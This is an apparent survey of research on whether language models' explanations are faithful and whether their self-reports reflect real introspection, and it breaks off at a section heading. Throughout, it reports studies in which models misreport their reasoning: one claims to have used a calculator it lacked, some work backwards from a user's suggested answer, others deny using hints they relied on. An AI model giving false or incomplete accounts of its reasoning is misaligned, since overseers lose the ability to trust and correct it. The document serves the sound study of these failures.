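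Without any suggestion from the user, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had found the cosine with a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though the method could have missed one. The model could therefore produce similar-looking steps by calculating, guessing, or working backwards.

The changed suggestions are the best evidence, because the backwards account predicted how the final answer would change and the forwards account did not. But Lindsey and colleagues chose an artificial problem and already suspected what they would find. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to the user's number, since the method holds attention patterns fixed. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) provide broader evidence from several families of models, where they trained probes that can detect motivated reasoning from activations even before the model has written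 any reasoning.

### Leaving a cause out

Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation. In many of the failures in cue tests, however, the model has only left out the cue, and the reasons it states may be real. Suppose a doctor says she chose a drug because it is safe in pregnancy, but doesn't mention that a colleague recommended it. Her explanation is incomplete but may be entirely true. It would be false if she said that nobody had recommended the drug.

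Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that cue tests confuse these two faults. No short explanation can list everything that influenced an answer. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the chains of thought behind cue-following answers didn't mention the cue. When they replaced these chains of thought with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the cue.

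They also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains of thought would mention the cue. For n responses that followed the cue, c of which mentioned it, this is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With 16 attempts and a cue from a supposed Stanford professor, the chance reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B. It stayed below 50% for the other two models, and extra attempts made little difference when the cue was in metadata or a pattern of black squares.

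This shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but it is weaker evidence of what a user would be told, because a user normally sees one attempt. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the cue, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%.

A cue can also affect the reasoning without appearing in it. Zaman and Srivastava found that part of the cue's effect on the answer passed through chains of thought that never mentioned the cue. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives a similar account, in which the cue nudges the reasoning towards one option as the model writes. A chain of thought mostly serves to reach an answer, and mentioning the cue may not help.

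Models sometimes give false explanations as well as incomplete ones. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models used hints in the question but said they saw none. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) describes contradictory answers given without any hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "Yes" to conflicting questions about the release dates of two films and produced reasoning to support each answer, so at least one of the two arguments was wrong.

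An omission can also mislead people about what the model will do next, even when the explanation given is true. The doctor's patient might reasonably expect her to choose the same drug without the colleague's advice, and would be wrong if the advice made the difference.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

Counterfactual simulatability measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's behaviour. The observer sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question. A good explanation should make the observer's predictions more accurate than they would be without it. The observer can be a person or another model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both.

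In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 18 models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The changed questions were real entries from the same datasets, mostly differing from the original in one or two details. Five other models then made the predictions, with and without the explanation. The researchers scored each explanation by how much of the possible improvement it provided:

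gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If observers predict correctly 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 6 out of a possible 20 points, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. Every model's explanations therefore carried information about how it decided, but even the best corrected only about a third of the observers' errors.

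The researchers also found that in roughly 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation was so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 controlled a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Following its stated principle would have meant going straight again, whereas a preference for sparing women would have led to both choices.

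A model's own explanations also helped observers more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of privileged access, meaning that the model can use information about itself that outsiders don't have. But the model may not need access to its earlier computation. It could reread the patient's details, weigh them as it usually does, and describe the result. An observer could learn a good deal about the model's habits from that description, even if the model had no record of how it reached its first answer.

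In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of more unusual behaviour. They had an AI agent search real conversations for unexpected responses and change the prompts to find out what caused them. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B said that the call randomNum(10, 2) would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The code named the function's two inputs "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

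Another model then tried to predict which changes to a prompt would matter. The researchers gave it three tools that read the first model's activations, and treated each tool's output as an explanation. The model predicted no better with any of these tools than it did from the conversation alone. Training a model on the results of such experiments improved its predictions of its own behaviour, including in cue tests that weren't part of its training. Training it to explain its behaviour gave mixed results.

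This doesn't contradict the result of Mayne and colleagues, who tested the reasons models give rather than readings of their activations, but it does suggest a limit on that result. They used decisions based on visible details such as age and cholesterol, which are natural to mention in an explanation. The cause of a surprising response can be something few people would think to mention, like the name of an input. A model's own explanations may therefore help less with the odd responses that people especially want explained.

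Researchers can also ask a model to edit a question so that its answer will change, then give it the edited question to check whether it does. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. Mayne and colleagues found no such clear trend for the gain among commercial models, so the two tests seem to measure somewhat different abilities.

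### Does the explanation use the cue?

A model's explanation may be useful even if it is a guess made after the answer. Eftekharizadeh argued that a post hoc explanation need not use the activations that produced the answer, and designed experiments to look for a link between the two. The experiments used four small models and 2,116 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Each question came with a statement that a domain expert had chosen option X, which was always wrong. The prompt then gave X as the model's answer and asked why the model had chosen it.

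In three of the models, the cue raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points. The cue appeared as a reason in the explanations for 6.4% of items in Qwen3-8B and at most 1.8% in each of the other three models. The explanations were limited to 48 tokens, and an automatic search missed several mentions because the text broke off just before the word for the expert. The cue might have appeared as a reason more often in longer explanations.

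The model might have ignored the cue when it wrote the explanation, or used the cue without mentioning it. The text alone doesn't show which happened. Eftekharizadeh considers three kinds of internal evidence that researchers often offer, and pairs each with a control that should expose a false positive.

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Why it falls short | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
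| Attribution: a few components account for most of the effect | These components may matter for any fluent text | Components of the same kind, layer and general importance |
| Transport: activations copied from the answering run change the explanation | Any foreign activation might change it | Activations from a run with a different cue |
| Recoverability: a direction in the activations reveals which option the cue named | The information may be present but unused | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

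Only the difference between the real effect and the control's effect counts as evidence about the cue. Eftekharizadeh set the rules for the main test before looking at its final results, because a researcher who keeps trying new methods will eventually find one that seems to work.

Attribution failed during development because the most important components had 1.85 times the effect of randomly chosen ones, and the required factor was 2. In a related check on the answers themselves, a single random component reproduced 104% of the full effect.

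In transport, which uses activation patching, nearly all of the shift in the model's next-word probabilities came from inserting activations from another run, whatever cue they carried. The method at first looked more promising because copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run shifted the probabilities by 0.194 on the scale used. But activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189, and once Eftekharizadeh had matched the prompts for length, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

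The main test checked whether the cue's effect could be recovered from the model's activations. A fitted direction predicted how changing the cue would change the activations, with an R² between 0.94 and 0.97 in the first three models (1 would be perfect). But the prompt states the expert's choice, so it would be surprising if the activations contained no trace of it. Eftekharizadeh therefore removed the part of the activations along this direction to see whether the explanation changed.

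The strongest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where the intervention shifted the probabilities for the explanation's first word only 0.28% as much as changing the cue itself did. A random direction with similar statistical properties had a smaller effect. Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction after scrambling the labels for which option each cue named. This direction came from the same differences between activations, but without the information about which option was which. It still reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, although the rules required less than half.

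Most of that effect evidently didn't depend on which option the expert had named. The two directions removed similar amounts from the activations, so the control's effect wasn't simply due to a larger change. The control still wasn't perfectly matched, because scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options appeared together. In Qwen3-1.7B the intervention had no detectable effect, and in Qwen3-8B a second version had only about 0.01% of the effect of changing the cue.

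### One pass and several failures

Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested later, did pass. Here the successful intervention replaced the part of the activation along the cue direction with the value it would have had if the expert had named another option. The effect was again tiny, 0.047% of the effect of changing the cue, but clearly larger than either control's in all three repetitions.

However, the intervention along the cue direction changed the activations about three times as much as the one along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as much as the one along the random direction. A larger change could have had a larger effect regardless of the information it carried. The test also kept X as the answer while changing the expert's choice, so the expert agreed with the answer in one condition and disagreed in the other. The model might have responded to the disagreement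 rather than to the particular option the expert chose.

Eftekharizadeh reported the pass with both alternative explanations and did not change the rules afterwards. An experiment with interventions of equal size could test the first alternative. To test the second, researchers would need to change which option the expert named without changing whether the expert agreed with the answer.

The failures don't show that explanations make no use of the cue. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that such use is "not established". Each intervention in the main test changed one direction, at one token position and in one layer, chosen because the cue was easiest to read there. In Llama-3.2-3B, changing the cue had several hundred times the effect of removing the fitted direction. Nearly all of the cue's effect therefore came through a route the intervention didn't block, perhaps through attention to the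 expert's words or through several positions at once.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about ordinary explanations. When a model had resisted the cue and chosen another option, the prompt still presented X as its answer and asked it to explain that answer, so the model had no real choice of X to look back on.

### Fluent self-criticism

Some explanations sound trustworthy because the model admits a fault. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) compared such admissions with the quality of the judgments behind them. Three students, a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old female and a 45-year-old male, had handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. The youngest had written the most formal answer. Lee asked six models to match the answers to the writers and state how confident they were.

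| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Random guessing would get a third of the matches right, so the bottom three did no better than chance. DeepSeek V4 attributed the 17-year-old's answer to one of the adults 90% of the time.

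Lee then told the models who had written each answer and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4, which had the lowest accuracy and highest confidence, cited its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. This is plausible, because the weaker models did tend to attribute formal writing to an older person. But the model could have written the same criticism just from learning that a teenager wrote the formal answer, without any access to how it had made the mistake. Lee identified these explanations by searching for words beginning with "stereotyp", so the count measures how often the model mentioned stereotyping, not whether its diagnosis was right.

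Each session also started afresh, so the self-criticism could not improve the model's other judgments. The result shows that a model can describe an error well and still be bad at avoiding it, but it does not show that the model failed to learn from its own advice.

Another part of the study comes closer to testing the diagnosis. Before the models answered, Lee told them that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher. If a model gets the ages wrong because it treats formality as a sign of maturity, one might expect this reminder to help. It improved one model's accuracy by 21 points and raised another's to the maximum, but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models, including DeepSeek V4. The diagnosis may still be correct, since a model may keep relying on a stereotype after being warned about it. With only three short texts on one topic,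 the study can't show how common such errors are, but it gives a reason not to treat a model's frank admission as evidence that it has identified the cause.

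## What a self-report must show to count as introspection

To count as introspection, a self-report such as an admission of stereotyping should depend on something inside the model. Researchers disagree about what else it needs, and their disagreement starts from experiments on people.

### How well people know their own reasons

In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described people who were confident and wrong about why they had done something. In one experiment, shoppers compared a row of identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. They said they had chosen based on quality, and nearly everyone denied that position had mattered when the experimenters asked.

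In another experiment, participants learned lists of words, some of which made particular answers to later questions more likely. The participants guessed which words had influenced them, and outsiders tried to guess the same thing. The outsiders' guesses were unrelated to the real effects but agreed closely with the participants' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying common-sense theories about what influences people. Because both groups guessed badly, the experiment doesn't show how they would compare on a question that people can answer well.

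In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice and explained the choice as if it were their own, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

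All these experiments asked about causes. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that people report much better on what they are attending to at the moment. Someone who says "carry the one" while adding 36 and 59 aloud is voicing a thought they already have. But to explain the choice of stockings, people have to name a cause that may never have been in mind, and they can only infer it. A model could likewise be good at reporting what it currently represents and bad at reporting why it gave an answer.

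### Three standards for models

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger to explain privileged access. Hungry people know directly that they are hungry, while everyone else has to go by their face, words or blood tests. In the paper's definition, a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if its internal states make the quantity available to it and an observer who sees only its input and output text cannot reliably infer the quantity.

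The least demanding of the proposed standards comes from Comsa and Shanahan (2025). *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* counts a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. This excludes lucky guesses and statements the model merely picked up from its training text. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay that compares several definitions, objects that much depends on which causal processes qualify, because it is easy to think of roundabout ones that shouldn't.

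*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a higher standard, requiring the report to be more reliable than anything a third party could achieve with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is necessary because an outsider with a copy of the network could always run it again and measure whatever the model had access to. A model that reports its state using little computation still has an advantage over an outsider who needs thousands of runs to discover it.

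In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept privileged access as a necessary condition and add that the report must come from a second-order representation, which is a representation of another of the model's own representations. They compare this to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every language model uses its activations, but to meet the second condition it must also represent them as its own states.

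Accuracy alone doesn't show that a self-report is introspective. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's size passes a threshold. The rule could be very reliable, and no outsider could match it by reading the text, but it only connects a measurement to a sentence. They would be more impressed if the same internal signal responded to several kinds of abnormality, if other parts of the model used it to hedge or change course, and if it could distinguish a real alteration from an activation that was merely large. They accept that they have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

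Jack Lindsey of Anthropic combined parts of these standards for experiments that place a known concept in a model's activations. A report on the model's internal state must be accurate and grounded. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) explains "grounded" as meaning that a change in the state would change the report. The model must also reach the report internally, not by reading its own earlier output. Finally, the report must come from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

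### A model guesses its temperature

The standards give different verdicts on a simple case. Temperature is a setting in the program that picks each token from the model's probabilities. If the network gives token i a score z(i), the program picks it with probability

P(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose one token scores 2 and another scores 1. The first is then 7.4 times as likely as the second at T = 0.5, but only 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. Low temperatures make the text predictable, and high ones make it varied and eventually incoherent.

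Comsa and Shanahan asked Gemini models to write something and then estimate their own temperature. At a low setting, one model replied that its temperature was probably "relatively low", judging by its recent responses. At a high setting, the model at first rambled, but it answered correctly when prompted to write more text and reason about it. The temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the estimate, so the correct reports met the lightest standard.

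The network never receives the temperature as an input. It can only infer it from the tokens in its context, which anyone else can read too. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* reports that when researchers repeated the experiment with more prompts and settings, asking for a "crazy" sentence often led the model to report a high temperature even when the temperature was low. Aoki and colleagues add that asking for a factual sentence generally led to a low estimate. Models did no better on their own text than on text from other models, and reflecting on a sentence they had just written gave them no advantage over judging it from outside, so their reports don't count as introspection by the second standard.

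A model could have beaten the outsider by using its own probabilities. It can work out how likely it would have been to choose each word in a text, and another model's probabilities would be a poorer guide to that. It could therefore have detected that the text was full of words it would rarely choose. Even this would not meet the third standard, because it would only require a feature that responds to improbable words and makes the answer "high" more likely, and such a feature would not represent the model's own sampling.

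### Is self-monitoring introspection?

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova compares the temperature test to asking someone to write a paragraph about elephants and then judge from its style whether they felt anxious or confident. They may well be right, and the feeling may have affected the style. But they would judge a stranger's paragraph just as well, so they are interpreting a text rather than introspecting.

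The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that a person who feels hungry cannot sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" The person may misidentify the feeling but cannot be wrong about whose it is. A model that judges sampling temperature from text can be wrong about whose temperature it is judging, because another system might have written the text.

Zakharova also argues that introspection needs a subject who persists throughout, and that a language model has none. Only a written record connects one step of a conversation to the next, and different copies of the network in different buildings may process that record. Zakharova grants that someone could believe in a subject that lasts only for a single forward pass, so the case doesn't rest entirely on this argument.

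A third argument is that the lighter standard includes far too much. In a smart heating system, thermostats monitor each room, adjust the heat and send reports to the owner's phone. The body regulates sweating in a similar way, without introspection. If monitoring and reporting were enough, Zakharova says, introspection would be everywhere, and calling something introspection would explain nothing.

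The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish defend a less demanding definition: a system introspects if it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. They think human introspection may be only one form among many, and that other systems shouldn't have to copy it. Researchers can apply their definition without first deciding whether a model is conscious. Singh and colleagues note that, on one respectable theory, people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use on others. Disqualifying reports because they rely on inference might therefore disqualify many human reports too.

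Zakharova answers part of this well, arguing that Kammerer and Frankish never distinguish introspection from other self-monitoring. They need that distinction because they say that a scientist who works out their own mental state from brain images or behavioural data is not introspecting. The temperature reports don't seem to meet even Kammerer and Frankish's definition of introspection.

The absence of a subject matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a report is reliable. A thermostat's reading of 19 degrees is useful if the sensor works, whatever one calls the process. A model's report of its sampling temperature is unreliable because the word "crazy" in the prompt can affect the report more than the actual setting does. Whether there is a subject becomes important when someone treats a model's report of distress as evidence that it suffers.

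The way language models are trained also gives some reason to expect little introspection. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that pre-training consists almost entirely of predicting text by other authors. To continue a thread in which a Reddit user describes their visual imagination, a model needs information about Reddit users, and examining its own activations would hardly help. It also has no obvious reason to treat "I" in that thread as referring to itself. Later training might reward some self-monitoring, such as noticing uncertainty, but an ability developed for one purpose need not extend to others.

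### Does a model predict itself better than others can?

Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) tested models in much the way Nisbett and Wilson compared people with outsiders. In a design summarised in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second model predicted it. If everything the first model knew about itself had been visible in its behaviour, the second should have been able to predict it equally well.

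A typical question asked for the second character of the answer the model would give to some prompt. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a model could work out the answer internally and read off the character. If the answer would be "Paris", the model needs only that word and the ability to spell it to report "a". Singh and colleagues accept that this gives the model privileged access, because an outsider can't see the unspoken answer, but it involves no second-order representation. A model that predicts its answers this way might know nothing about why it gives them.

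Two models with different training will disagree about many things, so each may predict itself better than the other can even if neither introspects. The best comparison is therefore between nearly identical models. To address this problem, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

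They measured a model's grammatical knowledge in two ways, using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

The other measure comes from asking the model which sentence is better English, or whether each one is acceptable, and comparing the probabilities of the possible replies. If model A has special access to its own knowledge, its replies should match A's probabilities more closely than they match those of a twin, B.

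Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence. But within a model they agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the main test, Song and colleagues used the 294 pairs on which the models' answers differed enough to be informative. A model's replies predicted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they had no detectable advantage in predicting the model's own probabilities beyond what similarity explained. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, also gave no evidence of special access.

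This comparison is stricter than Binder and colleagues' but doesn't contradict their result. They trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues looked for an ability that models have without such training. The tasks also differ. A model may answer a question about grammar using what it has read about grammar, and it doesn't need to consult its own sentence probabilities to answer well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

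### Reporting preferences that nobody could guess

An outsider with good common sense can often guess a model's preferences. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, prevented this by giving models random ones. They invented 100 characters' shopping decisions, such as Macbeth choosing between condos and Thor choosing between refrigerators. Each option had five attributes, and a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute determined the choice:

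score of an option = sum of (weight × value of the attribute).

The character took the option with the higher score. For instance, with a weight of 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, Macbeth would prefer small condos with high ceilings. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 such choices and never showed them the weights. They then used new choices to estimate the weights the models were actually using, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute.

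| Correlation with the weights the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the training examples | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The fine-tuned model's own report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Report by the original model, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Own report after practice on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models couldn't have found the weights by common sense, since the original models' guesses were nearly useless. They also couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because the conversations where they gave their reports contained no choices. A correlation of 0.54 still leaves about 71% of the variation unexplained. Training on half of the characters improved reports about the other half, and the correlations after training come close to the best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people, about 0.8.

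Practice also helped the models report preferences that nobody had trained into them, such as which cereal they thought Jean Valjean would like. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. But those preferences weren't random, so a model that knew *Les Misérables* could have guessed many of them without introspecting.

Plunkett and colleagues avoid calling any of this introspection. Fine-tuning on the choices might also have taught the models to state the matching weights, in which case they would recall a fact about Macbeth's taste without examining how they decide. Whether the models have privileged access also depends on how much evidence the outsider has. An outsider can't know the weights from reading one conversation but can estimate them from enough of the model's choices, as the researchers did.

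The same doubt applies to an earlier experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to prefer risky choices. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Models that had learned to write insecure code could likewise say that their code was insecure. No training example contained such a description, but *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites later work in which a single vector, specific to the trained trait, captured this ability. A vector that makes everything about risk more prominent could produce both the risky choices and the word "risk-seeking" without the model examining its own decisions.

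A model's description of itself does not always change when its behaviour does. For example, the models that Weckauff and colleagues trained on insecure code still identified as aligned. A model can apparently learn to describe a specific behaviour without drawing the more general conclusion about itself.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes judging a self-report by whether it shares computational structure with the decision it describes. One advantage of looking for this structure directly is that nobody has to interpret what the report says. In the Macbeth case, the test would be whether the parts of the network that weigh ceiling height in a choice are also used when the model states that weight.

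### Using self-knowledge without reporting it

Researchers can't ask animals how sure they are, so they let the animals skip difficult trials and check whether they skip the ones they would probably get wrong. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted this method to test language models for metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The aim is to maximise the team's correct answers, so a model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong should pass those questions to its teammate.

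Hard questions often look hard to everyone, so Ackerman controlled for topic, length, difficulty ratings and similar clues. After these controls, a model's decision to answer a question was only weakly linked to whether it had answered that question correctly before. The highest partial correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3. For models that reveal their token probabilities, Ackerman could use the model's uncertainty instead of its correctness, and the highest correlation was nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better, though the newest in the study dates from August 2025.

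The models made poor use of the information they had. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above the better player's, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Several models passed on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Claude Opus 4.1 often volunteered explanations of its decisions, but these contradicted one another and sometimes themselves, so they would have been a bad guide to whatever signal it was using.

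The Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows which answer it would give. Ackerman showed it a question it had answered before, told it that its answer had been wrong without showing the answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model has to anticipate its old answer and avoid it. Models also change answers for no good reason, so Ackerman compared the result with a version that said only that the response had been lost in transmission:

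lift = (changes when told it was wrong − changes when told it was lost) / (1 − changes when told it was lost).

A model that changes 60% of its answers in the first case and 20% in the second has a lift of 40/80, or 50%, which is about the highest any model achieved. Some models could have produced their lift by picking at random, choosing something implausible or becoming more erratic. These alternatives did not explain the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on either set of multiple-choice questions Ackerman analysed.

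These games avoid the problem that a model can learn to talk convincingly about itself from human writing. But success in them doesn't require a second-order representation. Low confidence could directly make the "delegate" token more likely, just as a faint smell can make an animal hesitate without any thought about its own uncertainty. Singh and colleagues point to the same dispute over animals, which researchers couldn't settle from behaviour without evidence from the brain.

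### Rating a mood from 0 to 9

In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied numerical self-reports from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday matters such as meal planning. After each turn, they asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared the ratings with readings from probes built in much the same way as persona vectors, for example from text written under "happy" and "sad" instructions. They took each probe reading before asking the model for its rating.

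The ratings themselves were almost useless, because the model gave nearly the same number every time. Martorell and Bianchi therefore used the probabilities behind the number:

expected rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9).

If the model gives 60% to 7 and 40% to 8, it will normally print 7, but its expected rating is 7.4. If it gives 90% to 7 and 10% to 6, it will also normally print 7, but its expected rating is 6.9. The expected rating's rank correlations with the probe readings were 0.40 for focus, 0.51 for impulsivity, 0.68 for wellbeing and 0.76 for interest. Random directions in the activations showed no significant relation to it. In a larger Llama model, the probe readings accounted for up to 93% of the variation in the ratings for some concepts.

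The researchers also steered the model along a probe's direction, and its ratings moved as predicted. This is good evidence of a causal link, so the ratings do well by Comsa and Shanahan's standard. But the researchers' comparison with random directions doesn't test the second standard. Someone reading a cheerful conversation might also have guessed that the assistant was "happy", so the proper comparison is with another model that reads the same conversation and rates the assistant. The steering result rules out ratings that depend on the visible text alone, but steering could raise a rating by making happy language more likely, without the model representing its mood as its own.

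In practice, ordinary users never see the informative quantity, because it is calculated from probabilities that the program discards when it prints a digit. A user who asks the chatbot how it feels gets only the digit, which is nearly constant.

### What the input alone gives away

Other researchers have defined labels from a model's activations and asked the model to predict them. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave a model sentences about everyday conduct, such as telling a crying baby that you loved her or hated her. They chose a direction in the model's activations and labelled each sentence by which side of it the model's activations fell on. They then showed the model labelled examples in a new prompt and asked it to label further sentences. It did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

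Singh and colleagues suspected that the model was only sorting sentences by their content. If the direction separates kind acts from cruel ones, a model can learn the labels from the text, because the examples marked 1 describe kind acts. To test this, they shuffled the moral labels before fitting the direction. This still produced a definite direction in the activations, but it no longer matched anything obvious in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell close to that of always giving the more common label.

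For directions not fitted to moral labels, such as the one along which the activations vary most, a simple classifier matched or beat the model's predictions with the same number of examples. The classifier was trained on the token lists that enter the first layer, before the network has processed the text, so the task could be solved without access to later activations.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a model knows a fact and reads a conflicting claim, for instance that the capital of France is Rome. A score computed from the model's activations measures how strongly it holds each "belief", and the model has to predict which of three groups that score falls in. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only the two names, "France" and "Rome".

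| Model and belief | Model's accuracy | Accuracy from two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, the remembered fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, the contradicting claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, the remembered fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, the contradicting claim | 42% | 50% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The classifier was given no information that there was a conflict, so it probably relied on something as simple as how common the names are. It was also trained on far more examples than the 30 in the model's prompt, so the comparison isn't equal. But the classifier still shows that the information was in the input, which is all it needs to show.

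None of this proves that the models used only the input, and Singh and colleagues don't claim that it does. The shuffled labels are also a harsh test. People can report that they are hungry but not the activity of an arbitrary group of their neurons, and a model might similarly have access to meaningful states but not to a meaningless direction. A fairer test would use a meaningful state that nobody could infer from the text, as the test with random shopping preferences did.

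### Neurofeedback with a fixed sentence

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations. They adapted neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their own brain activity. In one form, a person tries to enlarge a circle on a screen. The circle's size depends on a scan of their brain, but nobody tells them how. In the language model version, the model saw scored examples and tried to produce the activations that went with one score. If those activations were typical of kindness, for example, the model could produce them by writing a kind sentence.

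Aoki and colleagues removed that option in September 2026 by making the model repeat the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn the model received a score from 0 to 100, and its only instruction was to raise the score. The score came from a probe that read the model's activations for positive feeling, moral acceptability or truth. A more positive reading raised the score in one condition and lowered it in another, and in a third the scores were random. If the model can control its activations, the probe readings should move in opposite directions in the first two conditions.

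In four Llama and Qwen models, the readings for positive feeling tended to rise in all three conditions, including the one with random scores. Aoki and colleagues compared the two informative conditions in 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure. In 45 of them, the difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction, but always small. More than half of these came from the sentiment data, and Qwen3-8B accounted for far more than its share.

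Forty-five is too many to dismiss as chance, but it needn't indicate control. Once the probe classifies a sentence as positive, the model receives high scores in the first condition and low scores in the second. If high scores alone make its activations slightly more positive, as praise might, the activations in the two conditions will diverge even if the model isn't controlling them. That would also explain why the effect was strongest for sentiment. Showing the model a fixed series of high or low scores unrelated to its activations would test this explanation.

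The negative result also has limits. Repeating a fixed sentence leaves a model little room to vary its activations, and Aoki and colleagues say that failing their test doesn't rule out an ability to control those activations. They also tested only small and medium-sized open models, and turned off reasoning before answering in the models that had that option.

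## Placing a known state inside a model and asking about it

To check a model's report against its internal state, researchers usually have to estimate that state with a probe, and the visible text often reveals the state too. Concept injection avoids both problems. Researchers choose a state, add it to the model's activations without changing the text, and ask the model whether it notices anything. Lindsey (2026) tried this on nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

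### How to inject a concept

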